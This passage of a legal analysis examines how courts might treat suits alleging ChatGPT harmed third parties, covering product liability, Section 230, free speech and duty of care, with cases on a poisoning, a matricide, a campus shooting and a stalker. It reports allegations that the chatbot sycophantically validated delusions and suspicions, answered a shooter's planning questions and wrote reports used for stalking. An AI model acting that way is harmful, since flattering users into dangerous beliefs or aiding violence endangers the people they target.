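A seller's statements about a product can support a warranty claim by someone who didn't buy it. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a mother bought her teenage son a golf training device called the Golfing Gizmo, which came with the assurance "COMPLETELY SAFE BALL WILL NOT HIT PLAYER". The ball hit him in the head and caused brain damage. The California Supreme Court held the makers liable, partly for breaking an express warranty, and rejected the idea that the slogan was just an opinion.

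The Model Spec contains nothing so absolute about ChatGPT's actual performance. The cases also differ in that the boy was using the device his mother had given him, whereas Gates was not using ChatGPT when he was allegedly poisoned. Gates would have to persuade a court that the Spec was part of his wife's bargain with OpenAI, that its protection extends to him, and that warranty law, which mainly covers goods, applies to a chatbot.

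Gates has a better precedent for a misrepresentation claim in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A 13-year-old girl alleged that a school administrator had sexually assaulted her. Officials at his previous schools had written him warm recommendation letters that left out complaints of sexual misconduct against him that they allegedly knew about. The California Supreme Court let her misrepresentation claims go forward even though she had never seen the letters, because the people who relied on them had put her in danger.

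On that reasoning, Gates need not have read the Model Spec himself, but someone must have relied on it in a way that led to his injury. The obvious candidate is his wife, but someone seeking help with a poisoning would not choose ChatGPT because OpenAI promised it would refuse. Gates could argue instead that she trusted ChatGPT's view of her marriage because OpenAI advertised it as reliable. That theory is coherent, but it depends more on the advertisements than on the Spec, and he would have to prove several causal steps linking her trust to his illness.

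### When the law makes a developer keep its word

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how much easier it is to enforce a published document when a statute requires the developer to follow it. Developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Breaking that framework is itself a violation, so the state does not have to prove that anyone read it, relied on it or suffered harm. The act also bans materially false statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

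OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for severe risks, is the kind of document the act covers. Florida repeats the Raines' allegation that GPT-4o got a single week of safety testing, and adds that the framework called for extensive evaluation. No statute required OpenAI to follow the framework at the time, so Florida has to argue that the company misled people or acted carelessly. If OpenAI ignored a testing requirement in its framework today, California could penalize the breach directly.

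The act does not cover the Model Spec itself, because the Spec is a general guide to how a model should answer people. OpenAI could bring parts of the Spec under the act by writing them into its framework, but it has little reason to include rules on flattery or marital advice. Gates's case also falls outside the act because of its date and scale.

Legislators who wanted to extend this approach to behavior specifications would have to define compliance. A developer can comply with a testing plan by running the tests, but if every reply that broke a specification were a violation, every large developer would break the law constantly. It would be more realistic to require developers to train and test their models against the published rules and to report how often the models failed.

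## Product, speech or assistance: the Winter, Rice and Garcia rulings

The Model Spec can help James Gates only if the law lets him sue over a chatbot's words. American courts have long hesitated to hold anyone liable for what readers do with information, even when it is wrong or dangerous. Federal rulings on a mushroom guide (Winter), a murder manual (Rice) and a chatbot companion (Garcia) show how far that protection extends. None of them binds the San Francisco court hearing Gates's case, but both sides will probably cite all three.

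### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law ruled for the publisher, Putnam. Judge Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. He thought strict liability for ideas would deter people from writing about how to keep bees or cut down trees. The plaintiffs offered to limit the rule to instruction books for dangerous activities, but he refused because he saw no clear line between a book on exercising properly and one on living a good life. The negligence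 claim also failed. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, though it "may of course assume such a burden".

If ChatGPT only told Cheryl Gates that oleander is poisonous, its reply resembles an entry in a plant guide, and *Winter* is a serious obstacle to strict liability. The mushroom guide in that case was allegedly dangerous because it was wrong. A judge who won't impose strict liability for false information is unlikely to impose it for accurate information about oleander.

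The negligence ruling in *Winter* fits OpenAI less well, because Putnam sold a book someone else wrote, while OpenAI trained the system that wrote the replies. OpenAI therefore looks more like an author than a publisher.

Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and Sneed distinguished them from books because a chart, like a compass, is a technical tool. He suggested that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product. The Model Spec is the best public evidence of the result OpenAI wanted from ChatGPT.

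Among the chart cases, *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985) is especially useful to Gates. A California appeals court held that a chart was a product, and remarked on how deadly a navigation aid could be if it left out the highest land near a landing site, "contrary to its own design standards". Gates could argue that a reply the Spec forbids is a similar failure, and a San Francisco judge has to give *Fluor* more weight than a federal court's reading of California law. OpenAI can answer that a chart gives pilots technical data, whereas ChatGPT writes prose on all kinds of subjects. It can add that Sneed took *Fluor* to mean only that a product can injure people without physically striking them.

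OpenAI probably did not assume the burden Sneed mentioned. His example was the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had examined a product and issued a limited warranty for it. OpenAI, by contrast, published the Spec with an admission that its models fall short of it.

### The murder manual

On 3 March 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired him in order to get $2 million that Trevor had received for earlier injuries. Perry had followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

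Paladin's defense relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. For the purposes of that argument, it formally agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge Luttig (1997) distinguished between advocating crime in the abstract, which the Constitution protects, and helping someone commit a crime. Such help isn't protected just because it consists of words. Courts had already rejected free-speech defenses from people who sold instructions for making illegal drugs or coached others in filing false tax returns. Luttig thought the manual so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the killer.

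Luttig also cautioned, in a point that matters a great deal for chatbots, that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability if a publisher merely knew, or could have foreseen, that someone might misuse its information. Otherwise, people who write for large, mixed audiences could face ruinous suits over innocent work. Luttig didn't have to settle the point, because Paladin had admitted its purpose. Even without the admission, he wrote, a jury could infer intent from the book's stated aim, its praise of murder, its marketing to criminals and the lack of any genuine lawful use.

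The case never reached a jury. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, the publisher's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

Each of Luttig's signs of intent would favor OpenAI. It sells a general assistant, advertises it to farmers and family businesses, and has hundreds of millions of users with lawful purposes. The Model Spec is good evidence for the defense on intent, because OpenAI wrote in it that it did not want its model to help with violence. Gates can't realistically show that OpenAI had the intent that Paladin admitted.

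Gates can still use *Rice* to argue that the Constitution doesn't automatically protect step-by-step help with a murder. OpenAI will quote Luttig's caution about foreseeability, since negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen. Gates's best reply is that Luttig was worried about people who publish one text to thousands of strangers, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote for one woman who had been confiding in it for months. That reply is persuasive for a personalized plan but weaker for general facts about oleander, which gardeners and crime novelists also ask for.

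### The chatbot companion

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He grew attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* queen and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of Garcia's claims go forward, dismissing only one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Judge Anne Conway started from much the same distinction as Sneed. She noted that courts had refused to treat video games as products when plaintiffs blamed a game's ideas for inspiring a player to stab or kill someone. OpenAI is likely to cite those cases because the victims, like James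 Gates, were not the users. But Conway also cited a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone who said the app had distracted the driver who hit them.

Garcia complained about both what the characters said and how the app worked. She alleged that it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that stuttered and said "uhm" like people. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

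Character Technologies also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway let the company assert that right on their behalf, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that an algorithm may be expressive when it carries out a person's choice to exclude a message, but perhaps not when a platform's owners leave that judgment to an AI.

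Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that chatbot output is speech and that ruling otherwise would deter developers. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia and now represents Gates, may have overstated the ruling. Its *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) says Conway reached the question of whether the language model itself is a defective product. She had ruled on the app, and only for some claims. The difference matters to Gates, who complains mainly about what the model wrote, not about missing age checks.

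The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order is an early ruling under Florida law. A California judge may find it helpful but doesn't have to follow it.

### What courts decided in 2026

OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases. If a court agrees that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims fail. The question was still open when National Law Review published *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* in May 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether any court has since decided it for ChatGPT.

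Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled against OpenAI in April, refusing to put *Lyons v. OpenAI* on hold while a related case went through the state courts. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Both cases include strict liability claims, so his ruling means the federal and state judges could decide that question differently.

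The social media cases are further along. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The post also argues that California should treat such features as products, which suggests that the law is still unsettled. Conway found the same uncertainty in 2025. She cited one California judge who thought Facebook was more like a service, and a federal judge in the state who allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms.

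The March verdict helps Gates to a limited extent because it shows that a plaintiff can win on negligent design without first proving that an online platform is a product. But Meta expects to overturn the verdict on appeal, and a feed that keeps a teenager scrolling is very different from a chatbot that allegedly helped with a poisoning.

Congress could also change the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes a White House framework with a recommendation against letting states hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The recommendation alone doesn't bind a California judge, but a federal law to that effect could end suits like Gates's, because the alleged crime was his wife's.

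### Where the alleged defect lies

The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases have tried to keep their claims on the product side of Conway's distinction. In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California, they blame features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. Gates could do the same, but he would then find causation harder to prove.

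| What Gates could call the defect | Main legal obstacle | Link to his alleged illness |
|---|---|---|
| Information about poisons and how to hide them | *Winter*, because it resembles the contents of a book | Short, if his wife used what she learned |
| Features such as validation and memory | OpenAI can say that changing them means changing what ChatGPT says | Long, running from her growing suspicions to a decision to poison him |
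| Personal help with a plan | No ruling here treats tailored help as a product | Short, but it depends on logs that are not public |

A rough test for whether a defect is in a feature or in its content is whether a lawyer could describe the defect without quoting the chatbot. A missing age check easily passes this test. Sycophancy mostly passes, because it is a tendency to agree with users whatever they believe. The autopsy reply fails, because the objection is to what ChatGPT told her.

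OpenAI can still object that a jury can't condemn sycophancy without deciding what ChatGPT should have written instead. Gates could answer that the tendency doesn't depend on any particular message, because a sycophantic model would also have agreed with him if he had been the one complaining about the marriage.

Memory is a harder feature to attack. A system that remembered months of grievances could tailor its help to them, but it could also have recognized a dangerous pattern. Gates would have to argue that OpenAI used memory to make ChatGPT more agreeable and neglected to use it for safety.

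The worst allegation is best described as personal help. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), asks whether AI models are more like libraries or like "active advisors or participants". A library does nothing wrong by lending out a toxicology textbook, but a librarian who listens to a reader complain about her husband for months and then writes her a plan for poisoning him does something terrible.

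But the librarian is not a product, and the more Gates presents ChatGPT as an advisor, the more it resembles a service, which is what OpenAI says it is. That would weaken his strict liability claims but leave negligence largely intact, because people who provide services must also take reasonable care. If he has to choose, the personalized plan probably belongs in the negligence claim, and ChatGPT's general tendency to validate users in the design claim.

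### Whose knowledge and intent would count

The accusation that ChatGPT was a "sycophantic co-conspirator" combines two claims, and proving the first weakens the second. A conspirator agrees to a particular crime and intends it to happen. The more convincingly Gates shows that ChatGPT endorsed whatever users told it, the less its agreement with his wife looks like a shared purpose. Sycophancy fits a design claim, which requires no guilty mind, while conspiracy and aiding a crime both require one.

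In *Rice*, the relevant intent was the publisher's. Luttig used the manual's text as evidence of what Paladin intended, which made sense because Paladin had chosen to sell that text. Gates can't use ChatGPT's replies as evidence of OpenAI's intent in the same way, because presumably nobody at the company read them before his wife did and, judging by the Spec, OpenAI wanted different replies.

He would have to look for knowledge among the staff. The people who trained GPT-4o knew that it could be sycophantic but had probably never heard of Cheryl Gates. Only someone who reviewed flagged accounts might have known about her. Combining what these people knew still doesn't show that any one of them knew of a plan and chose to help with it.

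The aiding claim in *Garcia* survived, but the test is demanding. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that under Florida law the helper must actually know of the wrong, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had reported dangers in the technology behind the app. That alleged knowledge was of a defective product in general, whereas Gates would need to show that OpenAI knew of one user's plan. He could instead argue that the wrong was OpenAI's release of a defective model, but then he wouldn't need an aiding theory.

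The help must also be substantial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by offering terrorists the same services they offered everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies. ChatGPT falls between the two, because it is open to almost anyone but writes each reply for the person asking. A personalized plan would be strong evidence for Gates, at least on this point.

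A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If the law applies to conversations from 2025, OpenAI couldn't use that defense. But the law doesn't treat an AI system's output as its developer's knowledge, so it would do little to support a conspiracy claim.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. OpenAI reportedly invoked Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in any of the injury suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's motion in a Florida shooting case without mentioning either defense. In that motion, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the user's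 plans and had no duty to warn.

Section 230 protects a service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". ChatGPT's answers arguably come from ChatGPT itself, so the law wouldn't cover them. Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people speak by rearranging words they have come across, and that this doesn't excuse them when they defame someone. The article uses this point to answer the argument a developer could make that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote.

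OpenAI might do better by arguing that the user helped to write the reply. *Reason* reports that Goldman has suggested the law might come to treat a model and its user as "some kind of co-creators". If Cheryl Gates typed in her own plan, Section 230 might protect OpenAI from liability for her words, but it should not protect improvements that ChatGPT added. *Reason* also expects liability to depend partly on the rules a developer programmed into the AI and on what the user asked for. On that view, OpenAI could cite the Spec as a sign of reasonable safeguards, though a rule that its model didn't reliably follow is a poor safeguard.

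Recent rulings mostly favor plaintiffs. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter of the law firm Katten discuss *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (March 2026), in which a federal court in California treated advertising content from Meta's generative AI tools as potentially Meta's own creation. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 when a defendant first asks for dismissal.

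In April, Massachusetts's highest court also refused to let Section 230 block the state's claims that Meta had designed Instagram to be compulsive and misled the public about its safety. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* criticizes the decision, saying it may have eliminated the protection in Massachusetts altogether. Section 230 is therefore probably weaker than OpenAI's constitutional defense in *Gates*, where the most damaging words are allegedly ChatGPT's.

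### The First Amendment and the Spec

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to the suit. Readers have a right to receive information, a jury award can discourage speech as effectively as a ban, and OpenAI can say that people use ChatGPT much as they use books. Gates can reply, with Conway, that nobody has shown a model's output to be expression. He can also argue from *Rice* that help with a crime is unprotected even if it is speech, though he would then have to address Luttig's caution about intent. Or he can base his claim on ChatGPT's design. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes a court's observation that *Moody* left open whether companies can be liable for harm from "the design features of the platform themselves".

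Both sides can use the Model Spec. Barrett's distinction depends on whether a person chose the message, and OpenAI's staff made hundreds of choices about tone, neutrality and what to refuse. A newspaper's style guide would be evidence of editorial judgment, and parts of the Spec look fairly similar. But OpenAI also trains and tests its models against the Spec, as an engineer would with a design target. Designing a table saw also involves many choices, and those are not treated as editorial judgment.

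Even if the Spec records editorial choices, Gates can argue that those choices don't protect the replies he complains about. If a reply broke the Spec, OpenAI had already decided that its model should not send it, so the reply was hardly the company's chosen message. OpenAI could instead invoke Cheryl Gates's right to receive the reply, as Character Technologies did with its users' rights. Few judges would want to recognize a constitutional right to receive a personalized poisoning plan, though a right to ask whether a garden plant is toxic is much easier to defend.

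The Raines face a stronger version of the defense because they blame some replies on rules that ChatGPT allegedly followed. OpenAI can argue that the family wants a jury to punish an editorial policy. That argument would undercut its reliance on Section 230, because OpenAI would be claiming the words as its own choice while also attributing them to someone else.

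## When a user harms someone else: the Adams killing and the Florida State shooting

As far as anyone has reported, James Gates took no part in the conversations he is suing over. If ChatGPT hurt him, it did so through an act by his wife that would be a serious crime. OpenAI can argue that it owed him no duty of care and that his wife's decision, not its product, made him ill. Plaintiffs in several other suits face the same two arguments, and most of them have stronger evidence that someone was hurt.

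### Whether a bystander can sue at all

Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler when it swerved across the road into an oncoming car, which she blamed on a faulty drive shaft. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that the people in the other car could sue in strict liability, just as she could. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a careful maker and bystanders cannot.

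*Elmore* defeats any argument that Gates can't sue because he wasn't OpenAI's customer. It doesn't help him with his wife's role, because the Rambler hit the other car by accident, while Cheryl Gates allegedly poisoned him on purpose.

*Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018) is a closer case, and a worse one for him. On Christmas Eve 2014, a Texas driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, hit the Modisette family's car at highway speed and killed five-year-old Moriah. Her family sued in California, pointing out that Apple had filed a patent application years earlier describing a way to lock phones while people drove, but had never built it into the phone. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case on a demurrer. It held that Apple had no duty to stop drivers from misusing their phones, and that the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote for either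 negligence or strict liability.

The patent application was a bit like the Model Spec because it was a company's own account of a precaution it knew about. It may have shown that the precaution was feasible, but it established neither duty nor causation. Gates's best answer is that the phone gave the driver the same service it gave every caller, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote replies about the very harm that followed. This argument is strong if ChatGPT wrote a personalized plan, but weaker if it only told his wife that a garden plant is toxic, which is closer to the general service the phone provided.

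### Suzanne Adams

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker. On 5 August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's business partner Microsoft in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

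Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o and posted videos of himself scrolling through the conversations, so part of the record is public. ChatGPT told him he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him, that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. Cheryl Gates described a similar fear about her husband, but hers was at least possible, and a careful response to Soelberg called for much more doubt.

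The estate alleges that ChatGPT changed what Soelberg believed about his mother and that he killed her as a result. The public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. The estate also concedes that he was already unstable when he came to GPT-4o. As in *Raine*, that doesn't defeat the claim, but OpenAI will ask whether he would have killed her anyway.

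The Adams estate says OpenAI loosened its guardrails by telling the model not to challenge false premises and to stay in conversations involving "imminent real-world harm". The Raines, who are also represented by the estate's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, make much the same argument. A win for the estate could help Gates show that OpenAI owes a duty of care to people outside the conversation. It would help less with his argument that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules, since the estate objects to the rules themselves.

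Soelberg's estate sued separately over his suicide in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court on 29 December 2025. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in favor of the coordinated state proceeding that includes the Adams case. OpenAI had relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside, in exceptional circumstances, for a state case that is substantially the same.

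Daily Journal reports that Seeborg, in his order of 13 April 2026, found that a case about killing someone else could come out differently from a case about suicide, and that none of the doctrine's factors favored deferring. He also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts have to defer. The order decided only where the dispute could proceed, and did not address whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty of care or whether ChatGPT caused either death.

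Seeborg reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks the defendant knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about harm to others. This matters for Gates because most of the coordinated cases concern people who harmed themselves or became deluded. Evidence that OpenAI knew of those dangers won't automatically show that it knew a user might attack her husband.

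The Adams case may also give Gates an early indication of how a court would decide which state's law applies. Adams died in Connecticut, Gates says he fell ill in North Carolina, and both suits are in San Francisco.

### The Florida State shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The dead were Tiru Chabba, who worked for a food service company, and Robert Morales, a campus dining coordinator. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026).

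Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026. Madison Askins, who says a bullet struck her, sued OpenAI and Altman in July. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reports that another survivor, Reese Gourley, filed suit in August.

These plaintiffs have chat logs that Florida investigators obtained. Joshi alleges in her *Complaint* that over several months Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely, bullied and depressed, and discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings with it. ChatGPT allegedly answered his questions about his guns, what makes a shooting national news, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked what would happen if there were a shooting at Florida State, and it described the likely reaction. Joshi also says that ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist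 and twice gave him a suicide hotline, which helps OpenAI.

The messages Joshi describes are mostly questions and do not announce a plan. She argues that together they would have alerted "any thinking human". Her claim would have been harder to believe before the shooting, because a worried student or a crime novelist could have sent most of the messages. But few novelists would have sent all of them, along with photographs of their own guns and complaints about being rejected.

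OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* reports that OpenAI "proactively shared" information with law enforcement after identifying an account it believed was Ikner's. Pusateri's statement is a reasonable answer to the charge of encouragement, but a weaker one to the charge that ChatGPT failed to connect the messages, because a series of accurate replies can still help someone commit a crime.

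The plaintiffs disagree about the Model Spec. Joshi says OpenAI's specifications were "designed to prevent the very harm at issue", nearly the same words the Raines' lawyers used and later dropped. Askins, in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), says the May 2024 Spec began to soften ChatGPT's refusals and that later versions banned fewer topics. But she also alleges OpenAI undertook to "design, implement, and enforce model specifications" to protect the public and did so carelessly. Both claims can be true, but a jury might reasonably ask why she wants OpenAI to enforce rules that she says made ChatGPT more dangerous.

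In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss one of the suits. According to Law360's summary, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

The first argument depends partly on facts. Joshi's negligence claim requires only that OpenAI should have recognized the danger. Whether it could have depends on what its systems were able to detect, which a judge normally won't decide on a motion to dismiss. The argument is stronger against Askins's claim that OpenAI aided the attack, because she has to show actual knowledge. She says OpenAI had that knowledge because the messages were in Ikner's chat logs, but she also says ChatGPT failed to escalate the conversations for human review, which suggests that no employee read them in time.

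The second argument is more legal and suits a motion to dismiss better. It also has some practical force, because the most explicit question came on the day of the shooting. A human reviewer might have had only hours, or less, to read it, find out who sent it and reach the police. Refusing to answer would have taken no time, so this objection is weaker against a claim about ChatGPT's replies than against a claim about warnings.

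Joshi had responded by mid-October. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, so the company has probably raised a speech defense. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled on the motion.

### Whether OpenAI owes strangers any care

*Rowland v. Christian* (1968) arose when James Rowland cut his hand on a cracked faucet handle in Nancy Christian's apartment. She knew about the crack and hadn't told him. The California Supreme Court held that people owe ordinary care to anyone their conduct might injure, and that courts should make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. To decide whether to make an exception, courts weigh how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy the defendant was, whether liability would prevent future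 harm, how much of a burden the duty would impose, and whether insurance is available.

Judges apply these factors to a whole category of conduct, so the question in *Gates* would be whether chatbot developers owe a duty of care to people their users attack, not whether OpenAI should have stopped Cheryl Gates in particular. A breach of the Model Spec doesn't answer that question, because a developer's duty would not depend on whether it had published a specification or how strict that specification was. The Spec is relevant mainly to foreseeability.

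The broad duty generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else. Courts make exceptions if the defendant's own conduct increased the danger, or if the defendant had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. Gates could argue both exceptions, but the first is much more promising.

**Making the danger worse.** In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chasing the disc jockey at up to 80 miles per hour forced Ronald Weirum's car off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the California Supreme Court held that the station owed Weirum a duty of care, because its broadcasts had created the risk and reckless driving was the obvious result.

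If ChatGPT wrote a plan for a poisoning, Gates can argue that OpenAI's product added to the danger just as the broadcasts did. OpenAI can reply that the station's staff wanted listeners to hurry, while OpenAI's staff wanted the model to refuse. That difference matters more to blame than to duty, since a manufacturer owes care to the people its product endangers even though it doesn't want the product to fail.

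Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect other people. A therapist who recognizes, or by professional standards should recognize, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

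The same court narrowed this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), finding no duty to warn the neighbors of a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the area. The legislature then limited therapists' liability for failing to protect others to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

A court would have to extend *Tarasoff* considerably to cover ChatGPT. A therapist examines a limited number of patients and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. Even if *Tarasoff* applied, the Florida State victims would face the same difficulty as the neighbors in *Thompson*, because nobody could have told from the reported messages which people on campus were in danger.

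A duty to warn would have helped Gates only if his wife's messages had at some point revealed what she was allegedly planning. The messages clearly identified him, but as the person who might poison her. An OpenAI reviewer who believed them would have tried to protect her from him, and might have sent the police to the house to question him instead of her.

**A duty from OpenAI's promises.** Joshi argues that OpenAI's founding mission to benefit all of humanity is a voluntary promise to protect the public from criminals who use ChatGPT. Florida recognizes duties that companies take on voluntarily. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), the Florida Supreme Court held that a utility that had agreed to maintain streetlights owed a duty of care to a boy killed by a truck on a dark road. But OpenAI's mission is not a defined job like maintaining streetlights. A claim that OpenAI took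 on a duty through the Model Spec has a similar weakness, though monitoring accounts is closer to a defined job.

### When OpenAI had already noticed the user

A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to stalk her. In her *Complaint*, filed in April 2026, she alleges that ChatGPT told him he was "level 10 in sanity" and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, one of which gave her an integrity score of 26 percent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. (Doe doesn't have his chat logs. She relies on what he sent her and on emails he copied to her.)

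On 28 August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. OpenAI rejected his appeal that day, but restored the account the next day and apologized. In November Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked it to ban him. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she alleges it did nothing else. He later threatened her, and police arrested him in January 2026.

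Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that applies to someone who lends a car to a drunk friend. The claim fits her facts because OpenAI could lock the account whenever it wanted. The Model Spec hardly matters here, because the alleged mistake was an employee's decision to restore the account, and Doe says the weapons category doesn't appear in the Spec.

The November email is probably better evidence than the August flag. The flag concerned weapons, and a reviewer who found the man wasn't building a weapon might have had good reason to restore his access. Doe's email named the user and the victim and described the danger she says followed.

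On 13 April 2026, four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first told of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the November emails, if they are genuine. The order was temporary, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty. What the court decided in May is unconfirmed.

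OpenAI's alleged knowledge is also central to the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Askins alleges that in the summer of 2025 an internal team at OpenAI discussed roughly ten users who had talked to ChatGPT about extreme violence, and that senior leaders decided not to report most of them to the authorities. One was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out the shooting. IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'* reports that seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026 over a school shooting in Canada, presumably this one. If Askins is right, those families can argue that OpenAI noticed the danger and made the wrong decision, without having to argue about what it should have noticed.

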